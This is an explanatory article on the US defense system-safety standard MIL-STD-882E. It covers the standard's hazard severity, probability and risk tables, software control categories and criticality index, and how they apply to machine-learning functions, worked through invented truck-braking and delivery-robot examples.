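# Software criticality and code analysis under MIL-STD-882E, and the difficulty of applying them to machine learning

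## The standard and the terms it uses

MIL-STD-882E, *System Safety* (2012), is the US Department of Defense's standard for identifying how a military system could kill or injure people, destroy property or harm the environment, and for deciding what to do about each hazard. Engineers call this work system safety. They list a system's hazards early in its design, judge how serious each one is, reduce the risk where they can, and submit any remaining risk to an official with the authority to accept it. The method applies to hardware and software, from the first design to disposal.

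Under the standard, engineers also grade each software function by how much control it has over dangerous hardware and how bad the worst accident could be. They must analyse the code of functions with the highest grade. This requirement assumes that someone can read the code and find the rules the function follows. But the behaviour of a trained model, such as a neural network that picks out vehicles in camera images, comes from numbers fitted to data, so reading its code reveals little about what the model will do.

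### Editions and binding force

The Department of Defense issued the first MIL-STD-882 in July 1969 and has revised it several times since. Its *Standard Practice for System Safety* (2000), known as 882D, replaced a 1993 edition, and 882E replaced 882D on 11 May 2012. All the military departments and defense agencies may use the standard, and *Leveraging ISO 26262-2018 to Support MIL-STD-882E Compliance* (2025) describes it as a requirement in development programs across the department and every branch of the armed forces.

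MIL-STD-882E binds a contractor through the contract. If a contract or a request for bids cites the standard but names no specific task, only Section 3 (definitions) and Section 4 (general requirements) are mandatory. Most of the remaining pages describe tasks in management, analysis, evaluation and verification, each required only if the contract specifies it. The Department of Defense restored these tasks in 2012 after requests from government and industry. Appendices A and B are guidance.

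The tables that grade software and set the analyses for each grade are in Section 4, so they are binding by default. Appendix B, which gives advice on carrying out those analyses, is not binding by default, and neither is Task 208, the functional hazard analysis that engineers following Appendix B use to identify safety-significant functions. A contractor whose contract cites the standard without adding either one must therefore perform the code analysis but has considerable latitude over what it consists of.

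Parts of the department may also replace the tables with their own, with formal approval. One example is the Space and Missile Systems Center's *Tailoring for MIL-STD-882E Including SMC Safety Requirements* (2019). Another is the Department of the Air Force's (2026) supplement for its Arnold Engineering Development Complex. The supplement reduces the standard's four risk levels to three, counting a Serious risk from the general matrix as Medium but a Serious risk from software as High.

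US law requires federal agencies to use standards from outside government where that is lawful and practical, and the Department of Defense has looked for a replacement for MIL-STD-882E. Hales (2023), in *Department of Defense Joint System Safety Standards Working Group Status*, reported that a working group identified 31 candidates and found only one that merited a full evaluation, SAE International's GEIA-STD-0010. The group rejected it in December 2022, partly because it had no mandatory risk matrix and its language was not contractually binding.

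The department has amended 882E once, with Change 1 of 27 September 2023. The change was prompted by a plan to reduce civilian harm in military operations, which called for safety reviews of future weapons to consider features such as an abort after launch. According to Hales, Change 1 added a definition of civilian harm and a mention of civilian harm requirements, updated the citations of department policy, put the opening of Section 4 into contractually binding language, and tidied the paragraph after it. Hales lists no changes to the tables. The Air Force supplement for the Arnold complex, dated 1 May 2026, uses the Change 1 edition, and its software control categories and criticality matrix match those of 2012 apart from new labels. The severity, probability and risk tables are likely unchanged as well, but there is less evidence for them.

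Change 1 was still in force in mid-2026. GlobalSpec's *Standard Practice System Safety* (2023), an entry in a catalogue of engineering standards, lists it as active and most current. A successor, 882F, depends on the department approving a revision. DeLuca and Vega (2024) reported in *MIL-STD-882E* that the working group had listed 62 gaps for that revision.

### Hazards, mishaps and risk

The Department of Defense defines a mishap as an event or series of events that unintentionally causes death, injury, occupational illness, damage to or loss of equipment or property, or harm to the environment. A hazard is a real or potential condition that could lead to a mishap. For example, a frayed cable under load is a hazard, and a mishap occurs if the cable snaps and kills a deckhand. Severity is the magnitude of the mishap's consequences, probability is the likelihood that the mishap will occur,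 and risk is the combination of the two. Because probability refers to the mishap rather than to the failure of a component, a valve that sticks every week may still pose little risk if a stuck valve almost never hurts anyone.

Severity comes in four categories. The 2012 thresholds are these:

| Severity category | Harm to people | Harm to the environment | Monetary loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 Catastrophic | Death or permanent total disability | Irreversible and significant | $10 million or more |
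| 2 Critical | Permanent partial disability, or injuries or illness that may put at least three people in hospital | Reversible and significant | $1 million to under $10 million |
| 3 Marginal | Injury or illness with at least one lost work day | Reversible and moderate | $100,000 to under $1 million |
| 4 Negligible | Injury or illness with no lost work day | Minimal | Under $100,000 |

A mishap needs to meet only one of a category's criteria. If an uncrewed aircraft worth $15 million crashes in an empty desert, the mishap is Catastrophic (category 1) even though nobody is hurt. A single death also puts a mishap in this highest category, so an accident that kills one mechanic and an explosion that kills a ship's crew receive the same severity rating.

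Probability has six levels. Section 4 describes them in words, and Appendix A adds example numbers that a program can adopt. A program has to document whatever numbers it uses.

| Probability level | Over the life of one item | Example number (Appendix A) |
|---|---|---|
| A Frequent | Likely to occur often | 1 in 10 or more |
| B Probable | Will occur several times | 1 in 100 to under 1 in 10 |
| C Occasional | Likely to occur sometime | 1 in 1,000 to under 1 in 100 |
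| D Remote | Unlikely, but possible | 1 in 1,000,000 to under 1 in 1,000 |
| E Improbable | So unlikely that one can assume it may not happen | Under 1 in 1,000,000 |
| F Eliminated | Incapable of occurring | None |

Remote covers a thousandfold range of probability, while Probable and Occasional each cover a tenfold range. Level F is for hazards that are no longer present, and training, warnings and protective equipment cannot lower a mishap's probability to that level.

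Each number is a count of mishaps divided by a measure of exposure, such as flight hours, missile firings, miles driven or years of service. The verbal descriptions match the numbers only if the exposure is much shorter than the life of the item, because an event that happens several times in a vehicle's life cannot have a probability below one in ten over that life. The Department of the Air Force's supplement for the Arnold complex treats a probability without a stated exposure period as meaningless, and limits the period for facility computer systems to ten years.

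One severity category and one probability level together make a risk assessment code, such as 1A for a Catastrophic mishap that is Frequent. The matrix assigns each code a risk level:

| | 1 Catastrophic | 2 Critical | 3 Marginal | 4 Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A Frequent** | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| **B Probable** | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| **C Occasional** | High | Serious | Medium | Low |
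| **D Remote** | Serious | Medium | Medium | Low |
| **E Improbable** | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low |
| **F Eliminated** | Eliminated | Eliminated | Eliminated | Eliminated |

The Low risk level appears only in the Negligible severity column. A hazard that could kill someone therefore stays at Medium or above, however rare the mishap becomes, unless engineers remove the hazard or make its worst outcome less severe.

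In an example with invented figures, a recovery vehicle has a winch whose wire rope can part under load and whip back into the crew. Someone could die, so the severity category is 1. Records from older vehicles show four partings in every 1,000 vehicle-years. The engineers cautiously assume that each parting kills, and the program has chosen one vehicle-year as its exposure. The probability of a death is therefore four in 1,000, which is Occasional (level C). The code is 1C and the risk is High.

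The engineers then consider remedies in order of preference. The best is to design out the hazard, perhaps by replacing the rope with a rigid tow bar. The next options, in order, are design changes that lower severity or probability, engineered features and devices, warning devices, and finally signs, procedures, training and protective equipment. Programs should avoid relying on this last group alone when the mishap would be Catastrophic or Critical.

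A limiter that stops the drum before the rope reaches its breaking load is an engineered feature. If it cuts rope breaks twentyfold, to two in 10,000 vehicle-years, the probability becomes Remote and the code becomes 1D, which is Serious. Reaching Medium would require a rate below one in a million, about 200 times lower still. Moving the crew behind armour achieves Medium more easily. If the worst remaining outcome is $300,000 of damage, the severity is Marginal and the code is 3C, which is Medium even with the original rope and no limiter.

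The choice of exposure unit can change the assessed risk as much as an engineering change can. If the vehicle makes 100 pulls a year and the program measures exposure in pulls, the original rope breaks four times in 100,000 pulls. The risk assessment code is then 1D, and the risk drops from High to Serious even though the winch is the same.

The Department of the Air Force supplement limits the credit given to human action as a safeguard. It puts the probability of human error in safety-critical work at between one in 1,000 and one in ten. A hazard that depends on human action as a principal mitigation therefore cannot be rated less likely than Occasional. In the 2012 matrix, a Catastrophic hazard with that probability is a High risk.

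An authorized official must formally accept the remaining risk before the system exposes anyone to it. For Serious and High risks, a user representative must also concur. If field experience later shows that the risk is higher or lower than expected, the official must decide again whether to accept it.

### Safety-critical functions and software

Three further labels depend on the severity of a mishap, not its probability. Something is safety-critical if its mishap would be Catastrophic or Critical, and safety-related if its mishap would be Marginal or Negligible. The term safety-significant covers both. A safety-critical function is one whose failure to operate, or incorrect operation, will directly result in a Catastrophic or Critical mishap. It keeps that label even if it has worked faultlessly for years.

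The definition of a safety-critical item is wider. It covers any hardware or software that could contribute to a hazard of that severity, and anything installed to mitigate one. A monitor that blocks dangerous commands from another program is therefore safety-critical too. This affects any plan to make a trained model acceptable by surrounding it with safeguards.

The Department of Defense defines software as a combination of "associated computer instructions and computer data" that enables a computer to perform computational or control functions. A trained model consists of a fairly short program that does arithmetic and a file of weights, often millions of numbers or more. The program counts as instructions and the weights as data, so the whole model is software and the software rules apply to it. The definition also covers firmware, re-used software and commercial products, so a program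 office cannot avoid the rules by buying its model off the shelf.

Smith (2012), in *MIL-STD-882E*, traced those rules to two earlier documents. One is the Joint Software Systems Safety Engineering Handbook, whose version 1.0 the department published on 27 August 2010. The other is AOP-52, NATO's guidance on the safety of computing systems in munitions, whose first edition Smith dated to 9 December 2008. The standard defines the software control categories as the Handbook does, and the joint team that already worked on software safety supplied the expertise for the 2012 text. The 2012 edition changed the standing of this material by making the grading of software part of Section 4. The grading is separate from the risk matrix because engineers cannot estimate a software function's probability of failure from past records, as they can for a rope. The department still refers engineers to the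 Handbook and AOP-52 for details of how to carry out the analyses.

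## How the standard grades a function's control over hardware

A software function's grade depends partly on how much control it has over dangerous hardware. The Department of Defense rates this control with a software control category from 1 to 5, where a lower number means more control.

A category applies to one software function in one system. It depends on the function's autonomy, its authority to command hardware, and the system's ability to tolerate faults. The same code can therefore be in category 1 on one vehicle and category 4 on another.

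Engineers must first decide what counts as one function. Whitford (2015), in *MIL-STD-882E Software System Safety Tutorial*, recommended naming each function with a verb and an object. "Arm the missile booster" is about the right size. "Close the K1 relay" is too small and would break the analysis into too many pieces, while "perform a Standard Missile engagement" is too large.

The engineers then list the ways each function could fail. It might not operate at all, operate without a command, act too early or too late, or be unable to stop. It might also receive or send bad data. *Software System Safety Process in 882E* (Smith, 2012) places the grading after engineers have identified a hazard and assessed its risk, so they judge how much control the software has over that hazard.

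### The five categories

| Category | Name | What the software does | Who or what can step in |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Autonomous | Controls hardware | Nobody and nothing, at least not safely and by a planned means |
| 2 | Semi-autonomous | Controls hardware, or displays information that an operator must act on immediately | An independent safety mechanism, or the operator reading the display |
| 3 | Redundant fault tolerant | Issues commands that something else must complete, or supplies information for critical decisions | Redundant, independent mechanisms for each hazardous condition |
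| 4 | Influential | Supplies information that an operator may use | Nobody needs to |
| 5 | No safety impact | Neither commands hardware nor supplies or carries safety information | Nobody needs to |

A function is in category 1 if it controls potentially dangerous hardware and no control entity can detect a failure and safely intervene to prevent the hazard or mishap. Detection and intervention count only if they are predetermined, meaning that engineers planned them in advance, so a function is still in category 1 if a mechanic merely happens to be standing near the power switch.

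The standard does not define "control entity", but the term seems to cover machines as well as people. The Department of Defense's *Unmanned Systems Safety Guide for DoD Acquisition* (2007) uses a similar term, "authorized entity", for an individual operator or a control element. It also recognises that one machine may control another.

In category 2, the software still controls the hardware, but there is time for independent safety mechanisms to detect the problem and intervene. A note to the definition allows mechanisms that only partially mitigate the danger. One of Whitford's sample safety requirements describes such a mechanism, a separate deluge system on a missile launcher that floods a missile's canister if the launcher overheats or the missile ignites while held in place.

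Category 3 has two conditions for software that issues commands. A control entity must complete each command before it takes effect, and the system must have redundant, independent mechanisms for every defined hazardous condition. If software requests the release of a bomb but a crew member must also close a switch, that meets only the first condition. The system must also be able to detect a fault, announce it and recover quickly enough to prevent the hazard.

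Category 4 covers software that gives an operator information for making decisions but does not require the operator to act to avoid a mishap. The information can be no more than "safety-related", which means the worst possible mishap is Marginal or Negligible in severity.

Software belongs in category 5 only if it does not command safety-significant hardware, provide safety-significant information, or carry such information for other software. A program that only passes brake commands from one computer to another therefore does not qualify, even though it makes no decisions. The Arnold complex (AEDC) labels the categories A to E, and for category E software it requires only a statement of no safety impact.

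### Software that only displays information

Software with no connection to hardware controls can still be in category 2 or 3, because a person may act on what it displays. It is in category 2 if what it displays requires the operator to take a predetermined action immediately, and a failure or delay in the software would allow a mishap. An example is an alarm that tells a crew to close a fuel valve, because the crew has no reason to close it without the alarm.

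Information software is in category 3 if people use it to make critical decisions and several independent mechanisms back it up. *Software Safety Functionality Hazard Assessment* (Whitford, 2015) lists whether a radar track is friendly as a typical safety-critical decision in Navy weapon software. Software that tells an operator whether a track is friendly could be in category 3 if other, independent sources would expose a wrong identification.

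Display software cannot be in category 1, because the definition covers only software with control authority over hardware. This holds even if the operator has no other source of information and will do whatever the display indicates.

The 2012 wording of the display rule also seems to contain a mistake. A note to category 2 assumes that the time available "does not exceed" the time the operator needs to respond. Taken literally, this means the operator has just enough time at best. The sensible reading is that the time needed does not exceed the time available.

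### What an assessor must establish

To choose between the first three categories, an assessor needs to know whether anything can detect a failure, whether there is time to respond, and how many independent mechanisms can do so.

A failure is easy to detect when it looks different from normal operation, such as a frozen camera feed that repeats the same picture. It is harder to detect when software produces a normal-looking answer that is wrong, such as "road clear" when someone is standing in the road. Something else has to observe the road to catch that error.

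The time available runs from when the failure becomes detectable to the last moment when intervention would still work. Detection, decision and action must fit into that interval. The standard does not specify a minimum, so the assessor has to calculate the interval for each hazard.

The standard also does not define "independent". A practical test is to look for a single fault that could disable both the software and its safeguard. Two programs that use the same camera are not independent if mud on the lens would disable both. Different designs reduce the risk of a shared mistake. Whitford gives the example of the Boeing 777, whose primary flight software runs in three similar channels, each with three different computation lanes programmed in different languages.

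The number of mechanisms mainly matters for category 3, which requires redundancy for each hazardous condition. One mechanism may be enough for category 2.

An engineer who claims a category with less control should have to produce evidence for it. According to Whitford, an engineer claiming category 2 should document how the system detects each failure and which independent mechanism deals with the resulting hazard. For category 3, the engineer should identify the redundancies and explain how they control each type of failure that matters for safety.

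Whitford also noted that the category can differ between types of failure. A safeguard that works when software fails to act may be useless when the software acts without a command.

### One braking function in four designs

The figures in this example are invented. A military truck travels in a convoy at 15 metres per second (54 kilometres per hour). A trained model examines camera images and can recognise an obstacle 60 metres ahead. The function is "apply the emergency brakes".

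The brakes slow the truck by 5 metres per second every second, so it needs 22.5 metres to stop. When the obstacle comes into range, the truck has 37.5 metres to spare. It covers that distance in 2.5 seconds, and if the brakes come on any later, it hits the obstacle.

In Design 1, the truck has no driver, and the model alone commands the brakes. A remote operator watches the video and can send a stop command, but the video arrives one second late, the operator needs 1.5 seconds to react, and the command takes another second to reach the truck. The function is in category 1 because this 3.5-second delay means the operator cannot prevent the collision.

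In Design 2, the engineers add a radar unit with its own processor and power supply, wired directly to the brakes. If an obstacle comes within 30 metres and the brakes are still off, the unit applies them. The truck travels 3 metres in the 0.2 seconds the unit takes to act, then stops 4.5 metres short of the obstacle. An independent mechanism can now detect the model's failure and intervene in time, so the function is in category 2 for missed obstacles.

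The radar unit does not help if the model brakes the truck hard on an empty road and the truck behind hits it. The function is still in category 1 for that failure. One solution is to fit the same radar unit to the truck behind and keep the trucks far enough apart for the unit to work.

**Design 3 is in category 3.** The model can now only request braking. A separate brake controller carries out the request if the radar unit or a new laser sensor also reports an obstacle. The radar and the laser can each apply the brakes without the model, and each has its own processor and power supply.

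If the model misses an obstacle, either sensor can stop the truck. If the model commands braking on an empty road, the controller blocks the command, and the radar on the truck behind is a second safeguard. The function fits category 3 because something else must complete the model's commands and each hazardous condition has two independent safeguards.

**Design 4 falls in category 4.** The engineers disconnect the model from the brakes and put a driver in the cab. The driver and the two sensors now do all the emergency braking, and the model displays advice on how large a gap will give a comfortable ride. The worst result the engineers can trace to bad advice is a sharp stop that bruises a passenger, who misses a day of work. That would be a Marginal mishap, and the driver can avoid it without the advice.

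All four designs could use the same model, with the same weights and errors. They would differ only in how the model connects to the brakes and in the mechanisms around it.

A warning alarm is graded differently from the advice in design 4. Suppose the truck has a driver but no radar or laser, and the driver relies on the model to sound an alarm. The driver needs 1.5 of the 2.5 seconds available, so an alarm that sounds more than one second late is useless. This function is in category 2, although the model has no connection to the brakes.

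### Two meanings of "autonomous"

Under MIL-STD-882E, "autonomous" means only that nobody and nothing can safely intervene. Very simple software can meet that test, although in everyday use the word suggests a machine that can perceive its surroundings and make complicated decisions.

Whitford described a timer that prevents a weapon from firing for 20 seconds after an operator commands an inhibit. When the time runs out, the software removes the inhibit. The flawed version fails if the operator sends a new inhibit command just as the old timer expires. The software starts a new 20-second period but then finishes the removal it had already begun, so the weapon is no longer inhibited.

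Whitford did not assign this timer a control category. If nothing else would keep the weapon from firing, the timer would be in category 1, even though it only counts seconds and changes one stored value. A neural network with billions of weights could be in category 4 if, like the model in design 4, it only offers advice that nobody needs for safety.

The department uses "autonomous" differently in Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomy in weapons. *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy* (Scharre, 2023) reproduces the text of the January 2023 version with comments. The directive defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. A semi-autonomous weapon is intended to engage only targets that an operator has selected.

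The directive's definition of autonomy depends on who selects the target, while the standard's depends on whether anything can stop a mishap, so a weapon can be autonomous under one and not the other. Under the directive, a weapon that selects and attacks its own targets is autonomous even if an operator can override it. Under MIL-STD-882E, a planned override could put the firing function in category 2 if the override is independent and the operator has enough time to use it.

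Conversely, a "fire and forget" missile is semi-autonomous under the directive if an operator selected the target before launch. But its steering software is in category 1 if the crew cannot abort the flight and no other mechanism can correct the missile's course.

The directive defines an operator as a person, whereas the control entity that can intervene under the standard can be a machine. The directive also does not apply to unarmed vehicles. If the driverless truck in design 1 carries no weapons, the directive would not cover it, but its braking function would still be in category 1 under the standard.

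### Where assessors may disagree

Some of the definitions mention complexity in parenthetical notes. According to these notes, category 1 includes complex functions with multiple subsystems, interacting parallel processors, multiple interfaces and time-critical safety functions, while category 2 includes moderately complex functions with "no parallel processing, or few interfaces".

These notes make design 2 hard to classify. The radar unit can intervene in time, which points to category 2. But image-recognition models often run on chips that do many calculations in parallel, and a strict assessor might treat those chips as interacting parallel processors and choose category 1.

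The standard's general definition of a software control category mentions autonomy, authority and fault tolerance, but not complexity, which suggests that the notes only describe typical systems. But the Joint Services – Software Safety Authorities' *Software System Safety Implementation Process and Tasks Supporting MIL-STD-882E* (2018), a guide to carrying out the standard's software rules, tells assessors to consider the system's complexity, the autonomy of its functions "and/or" its command and control authority, which suggests that complexity can affect the category.

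The first reading fits the definitions better, because each one starts with what the software controls and what can intervene. Complexity still matters as evidence, because the more complicated a function is, the harder it is to show that a safeguard will detect all its dangerous failures.

Some functions do not fit any category exactly. Suppose a model identifies radar tracks as friendly or hostile, and an operator with no other source of identification uses its output to decide whether to fire. Category 2 describes a display that requires a predetermined action, but this operator is making a judgement. Category 3 requires redundancy, which the system lacks. Category 4 is for less serious information than this, since a wrong identification could kill someone. Without that redundancy, category 2 is a safer choice than category 3.

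The limit on category 4 is hard to reconcile with the matrix that combines control and severity. If category 4 information can contribute only to Marginal or Negligible mishaps, no category 4 function should have a Catastrophic or Critical severity, but the matrix includes entries for both. Whitford kept the limit, noting that category 4 applies only to safety-related information. An assessor who relies on the matrix instead could put a display in category 4 even if it might contribute to a death.

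A function's category can also become outdated when engineers connect an old system to a new one. The Department of Defense says engineers should re-evaluate all the control categories when they include legacy software functions in a system of systems, a group of connected systems that together provide some capability. They should examine both the functional and physical interfaces for ways the old functions could contribute to a mishap.

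Suppose the truck in design 4 calculates the distance to the vehicle ahead and shows it to the driver. Later, engineers link the convoy's trucks and use that distance to control the brakes of the truck behind. The distance calculation has not changed, but it now affects hardware directly. If nothing else can stop that truck in time, the function moves from category 4 to category 1. Because the rule uses "should" rather than "shall", a contractor might argue that the re-evaluation is optional.

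Assessors can also disagree when the definitions are clear, because the grade depends on facts about the design. They might assume different reaction times for a remote operator, such as 1.5 seconds or three, or disagree about whether two sensors that share a power supply are independent. The standard's mandatory section has no worked examples to settle such cases, and it does not specify how many interfaces count as "few".

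The Joint Services guide calls accurate assessment of the control category "imperative", but its instructions for choosing a category do not explain how to weigh complexity against authority. There is therefore good reason to expect assessors to disagree, although the wording cannot show how often they do. A program could measure this by having several assessors separately categorize the same design descriptions and comparing their answers. The documentation Whitford recommends would help resolve the differences, because a second assessor can check a named safeguard and a stated response time.

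## How control and severity set the criticality index, and where likelihood enters

A function's software criticality index (SwCI) combines its control category with the severity of the worst mishap it could cause. The index runs from 1 for the most critical functions to 5 for functions that do not affect safety, and it determines how much analysis and testing the function needs.

### The criticality matrix

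The Department of Defense sets the index with this matrix:

| Control category | 1 Catastrophic | 2 Critical | 3 Marginal | 4 Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1 Autonomous** | 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| **2 Semi-autonomous** | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| **3 Redundant fault tolerant** | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| **4 Influential** | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| **5 No safety impact** | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The criticality index is the table entry where the row for the function's control category meets the column for the severity. For example, a category 3 function that could kill someone has an index of 2.

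Only three of the 20 cells contain a 1: category 1 with Catastrophic or Critical severity, and category 2 with Catastrophic severity. An autonomous function whose worst mishap is Marginal has an index of 3, even though nothing can stop that mishap. If the worst mishap is Negligible, the index is 4 for control categories 1 through 4.

Moving a function from category 1 to category 2 changes its index only if the severity is Critical. Moving it from category 2 to category 3 reduces its criticality by one level at every severity except Negligible.

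If a collision could kill someone, the braking function in truck design 1, where nothing can correct the model, has an index of 1. Design 2 adds a radar unit that can brake, which makes the truck safer but leaves the index at 1. In design 3, the model can only request braking and two sensors back it up, so the index is 2. In design 4, the model only advises the driver on a comfortable gap, and bad advice could cause a Marginal mishap at worst, so the index is 4.

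Assessors who disagree over whether design 2 belongs in category 1 or 2 would still give it an index of 1. The choice between categories 2 and 3 would matter much more, since it would decide whether the model's code needs analysis.

Each software requirement that implements a safety-significant function also gets an index. The Department of Defense recommends recording the other requirements as "Not Safety", as evidence that a safety engineer considered them. If part of the department replaces the matrix with its own version, the new version should require at least as much work as the original, according to the guidance in Appendix B.

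### Why the matrix leaves out likelihood

The criticality index depends only on control and severity. Likelihood is part of the risk of the mishap, which engineers assess separately. It is easy to think that likelihood also affects the index, because the criticality matrix looks like the risk matrix and has the same four severity columns.

Section 4.4 of MIL-STD-882E explains why the index combines severity with software's degree of control instead of with probability. Estimating the probability that a single software function will fail is "difficult at best", and engineers cannot base the estimate on historical data. Software is usually specific to one application, and its reliability cannot be estimated the way hardware reliability can.

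Records of similar winch ropes help predict when the next one will break because ropes wear out, but software does not. The flawed weapon timer that Whitford described fails only when an operator sends a new command just as the old timer expires. How often that happens depends on how operators use the weapon, so a good record on one ship may be of little use for predicting failures on another ship with different procedures. A software update can also make the old record irrelevant.

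According to Appendix B, the matrix does not account for the likelihood of a software-caused mishap "in its initial assessment". The appendix adds that later analysis and testing may reduce that likelihood. If they do, the function's index stays the same, because its control category and severity have not changed.

Likelihood enters when engineers assess the mishap as a whole, which may have hardware, software and human causes. The Joint Services – Software Safety Authorities advise engineers to consider how the software affects the probability of the overall mishap, rather than assign a probability to each software cause. That probability and the severity then determine the risk assessment code. Engineers normally assign the first code assuming no safeguards. Adding safeguards usually lowers the probability but not the severity.

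Appendix B also offers an example of how to rate a software defect without estimating its probability. The engineer counts the independent safeguards that would still prevent a Catastrophic or Critical mishap if the defect occurred:

| Safeguards remaining | Risk level of the defect |
|---|---|
| None | High |
| One | Serious |
| Two | Medium |
| Three | Low |

The count is a rough substitute for likelihood, since a mishap that requires three more failures is usually less likely than one that requires none. But the count is the same whether a safeguard fails once in ten uses or once in a million.

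The index and the risk level can therefore differ widely. A function can have an index of 1 while the mishap it could cause is a Medium risk, because other parts of the system make that mishap very unlikely. The Department of Defense cautions that a low index number means the software needs more analysis and testing, not that the design is unacceptable.

### Assuming that the software always fails

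Engineers sometimes calculate a mishap's probability with a fault tree, a diagram that traces the mishap back to the failures that could cause it. An AND gate means all the failures below it must occur, so engineers multiply their probabilities if the failures are independent. An OR gate means any one of the failures below it is enough, so engineers can add their probabilities if they are small.

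When one of the failures is in software, the tree needs a probability that nobody has. The Joint Services – Software Safety Authorities advise setting the software's failure probability to one, which assumes that it fails whenever it is needed. This is meant to show how much the system depends on the software and how well the rest of the design would cope without it.

Invented figures for the truck designs show the effect. Suppose there is a 1 in 50 chance each year that someone steps in front of a given truck, and that a collision would be fatal. The brakes fail once in 100,000 uses, and the radar and laser sensors each fail once in 1,000. A developer guesses that the model also misses a person one time in 1,000.

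In design 1, the truck hits the person if the model or the brakes fail. In design 2, it hits the person if the model and the radar both fail, or if the brakes fail. In design 3, the controller brakes only if a sensor reports an obstacle, and either sensor can trigger the brakes without the model. The truck therefore hits the person if both sensors fail or the brakes fail, whatever the model does.

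With the developer's guess, the yearly probability of a death in design 2 is:

1/50 × (1/1,000 × 1/1,000 + 1/100,000) = 2.2 in 10 million

If the model always fails, the first 1/1,000 becomes 1 and the result is about 2 in 100,000. The same method gives these results for all three designs:

| Design | Using the developer's guess | Assuming the model always fails |
|---|---|---|
| 1: model alone | 2 in 100,000 (Remote, Serious risk) | 1 in 50 (Probable, High risk) |
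| 2: model and radar | 2.2 in 10 million (Improbable, Medium risk) | 2 in 100,000 (Remote, Serious risk) |
| 3: two sensors must agree to or apply braking | 2.2 in 10 million (Improbable, Medium risk) | 2.2 in 10 million (Improbable, Medium risk) |

Designs 2 and 3 look equally safe if we use the guess for how often the model fails. But if the model always fails, a death is about 90 times as likely in design 2 as in design 3, which shows how much more design 2 relies on the model.

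The result for design 3 depends on the sensors failing independently. If heavy dust blinds both once in 10,000 uses, the probability rises to about 2.2 in a million. This changes the probability level from Improbable to Remote, and the risk becomes Serious.

The sensors have processors, so they presumably run software too. If engineers set the failure probability of all that software to one, the safeguards no longer lower the calculated risk, and all three designs have the same 1 in 50 chance of a death. Engineers could set only the model's probability to one, but they would then need evidence for each sensor's 1 in 1,000 failure probability. The advice works best when the safeguards are hardware with a known failure record.

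The result is also a worst case, because it assumes the model misses every person. Nobody expects that, so a program that reported 1 in 50 as its best estimate for design 1 would almost certainly overstate the risk.

### Functional hazard analysis

Engineers obtain the severity and control category for each function from a functional hazard analysis. Task 208 of the standard describes this analysis, and the Joint Services – Software Safety Authorities break it into steps that amount to the following:

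1. Divide the system into parts and list what each part does, including any undocumented functions. Off-the-shelf components are especially likely to have these.
2. Work out what would happen if each function did not operate, operated incorrectly, operated out of sequence or operated at the wrong time.
3. Assign a severity to each consequence without considering how likely it is, and give the function the worst severity found.
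4. Identify the hardware and software modules that carry out each safety-significant function.
5. Choose a control category for each software function and read its index from the matrix.
6. Write requirements that would eliminate the hazards or reduce their risk.

The severity in step 3 assumes that no safeguards are in place. Safeguards count in step 5, where they can move the function to a category with less control. This prevents engineers from taking credit for the same safeguard twice.

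Task 208 also calls for the probability and risk assessment code of each functional failure. The example worksheet from the Joint Services – Software Safety Authorities has no probability column, but they recommend adding one if the contract requires it. A worksheet may therefore show control, severity and probability side by side, which could contribute to the mistaken belief that all three determine the index.

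### A delivery robot

*Functional Hazard Analysis and Subsystem Hazard Analysis of Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning Functions* (Nagy and Sivapragasam, 2021) tested this method on a fictional system inspired by Navy research. Two robots each carry a package to the same person. They ride part of the way on pickup trucks and then walk, following GPS waypoints that a mission planner chooses using machine learning.

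When a robot is close enough to the recipient, a switching function gives control of its navigation to a neural network. The network, which was trained on synthetic images, searches color and infrared images for the recipient's side profile and steers the robot around obstacles. When the network recognizes the recipient, the robot slows down, releases the straps on the package and holds it out.

Nagy and Sivapragasam classify delivery to the wrong person as a Catastrophic mishap because the packages are hazardous and valuable, and some people nearby look like the recipient from the side. Theft would normally be a security problem, but they treat it as a safety problem too because they wanted to study how the network avoids thieves.

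Their published example of a completed worksheet covers the mission planner. The analysis below applies the standard to their description of the robot's network, and the third column shows which parts come from them.

| How "guide the robot to the recipient" could fail | Worst consequence | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Does not operate: the network finds nobody | The robot stops with the package strapped in, and the delivery fails | Inference |
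| Operates incorrectly: the network chooses the wrong person | The wrong person receives the package, which is Catastrophic | Nagy and Sivapragasam |
| Operates out of sequence: the robot offers the package before the network identifies anyone | A passer-by takes the package, which is Catastrophic | Inference from their severity rating |
| Operates at the wrong time: the robot arrives late | The recipient leaves with the first package, and the second robot gives its package to someone else, which is Catastrophic | Nagy and Sivapragasam |

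The worst severity is Catastrophic, so that is the function's severity. The first failure may be harmless, but this does not lower the rating.

The control category also has to be inferred. The network controls hardware, since it steers the robot and triggers the release of the package. GPS can show where the robot is but not who is standing in front of it. The robots do not share images, so one cannot check the other's choice. The description mentions no operator who could stop a delivery to the wrong person. With nothing to detect the mistake and intervene, the function is in category 1.

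Category 1 and Catastrophic severity give an index of 1. An operator who watched the video and had time to stop the robot could move the function to category 2, but the index would still be 1. Nagy and Sivapragasam note more generally that when the severity is Catastrophic, categories 1 and 2 both give an index of 1, and category 3 gives an index of 2.

Likelihood would affect the robot's risk but not the network's index, which would stay at 1. Suppose a program assumes, as advised, that the software always fails, so the network chooses a lookalike whenever one is present. If a lookalike is present in one delivery in 20, the mishap is Probable and the risk is High. At a remote base where a lookalike is present in one delivery in 2 million, the mishap is Improbable and the risk is Medium.

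The switching function, a simple distance check with no machine learning, could have the same index. If it gave control to the network too early, the network might search a larger crowd and pick a lookalike. Unless something could detect and correct the early switch, the switching function would also be in category 1 with Catastrophic severity.

### Does the grading work for machine learning?

Nagy and Sivapragasam found no gaps in how a functional hazard analysis identifies which machine-learned functions matter for safety. They concluded that engineers can determine the severity, control category and criticality index exactly as they would for any other software.

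Their evidence comes from only one fictional system, which they were still building when they published. But the conclusion also follows from the definitions. Severity depends on what happens when the function fails, and the control category depends mainly on what the function commands and what can intervene. An engineer can usually determine both without knowing how the function reaches its decisions.

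The analysis may still be less informative for a trained model. "The network chooses the wrong person" is one line in the worksheet, but it covers errors caused by rain, poor light, similar coats and many other conditions. The engineer can assign the right index without knowing which of these will cause a mistake.

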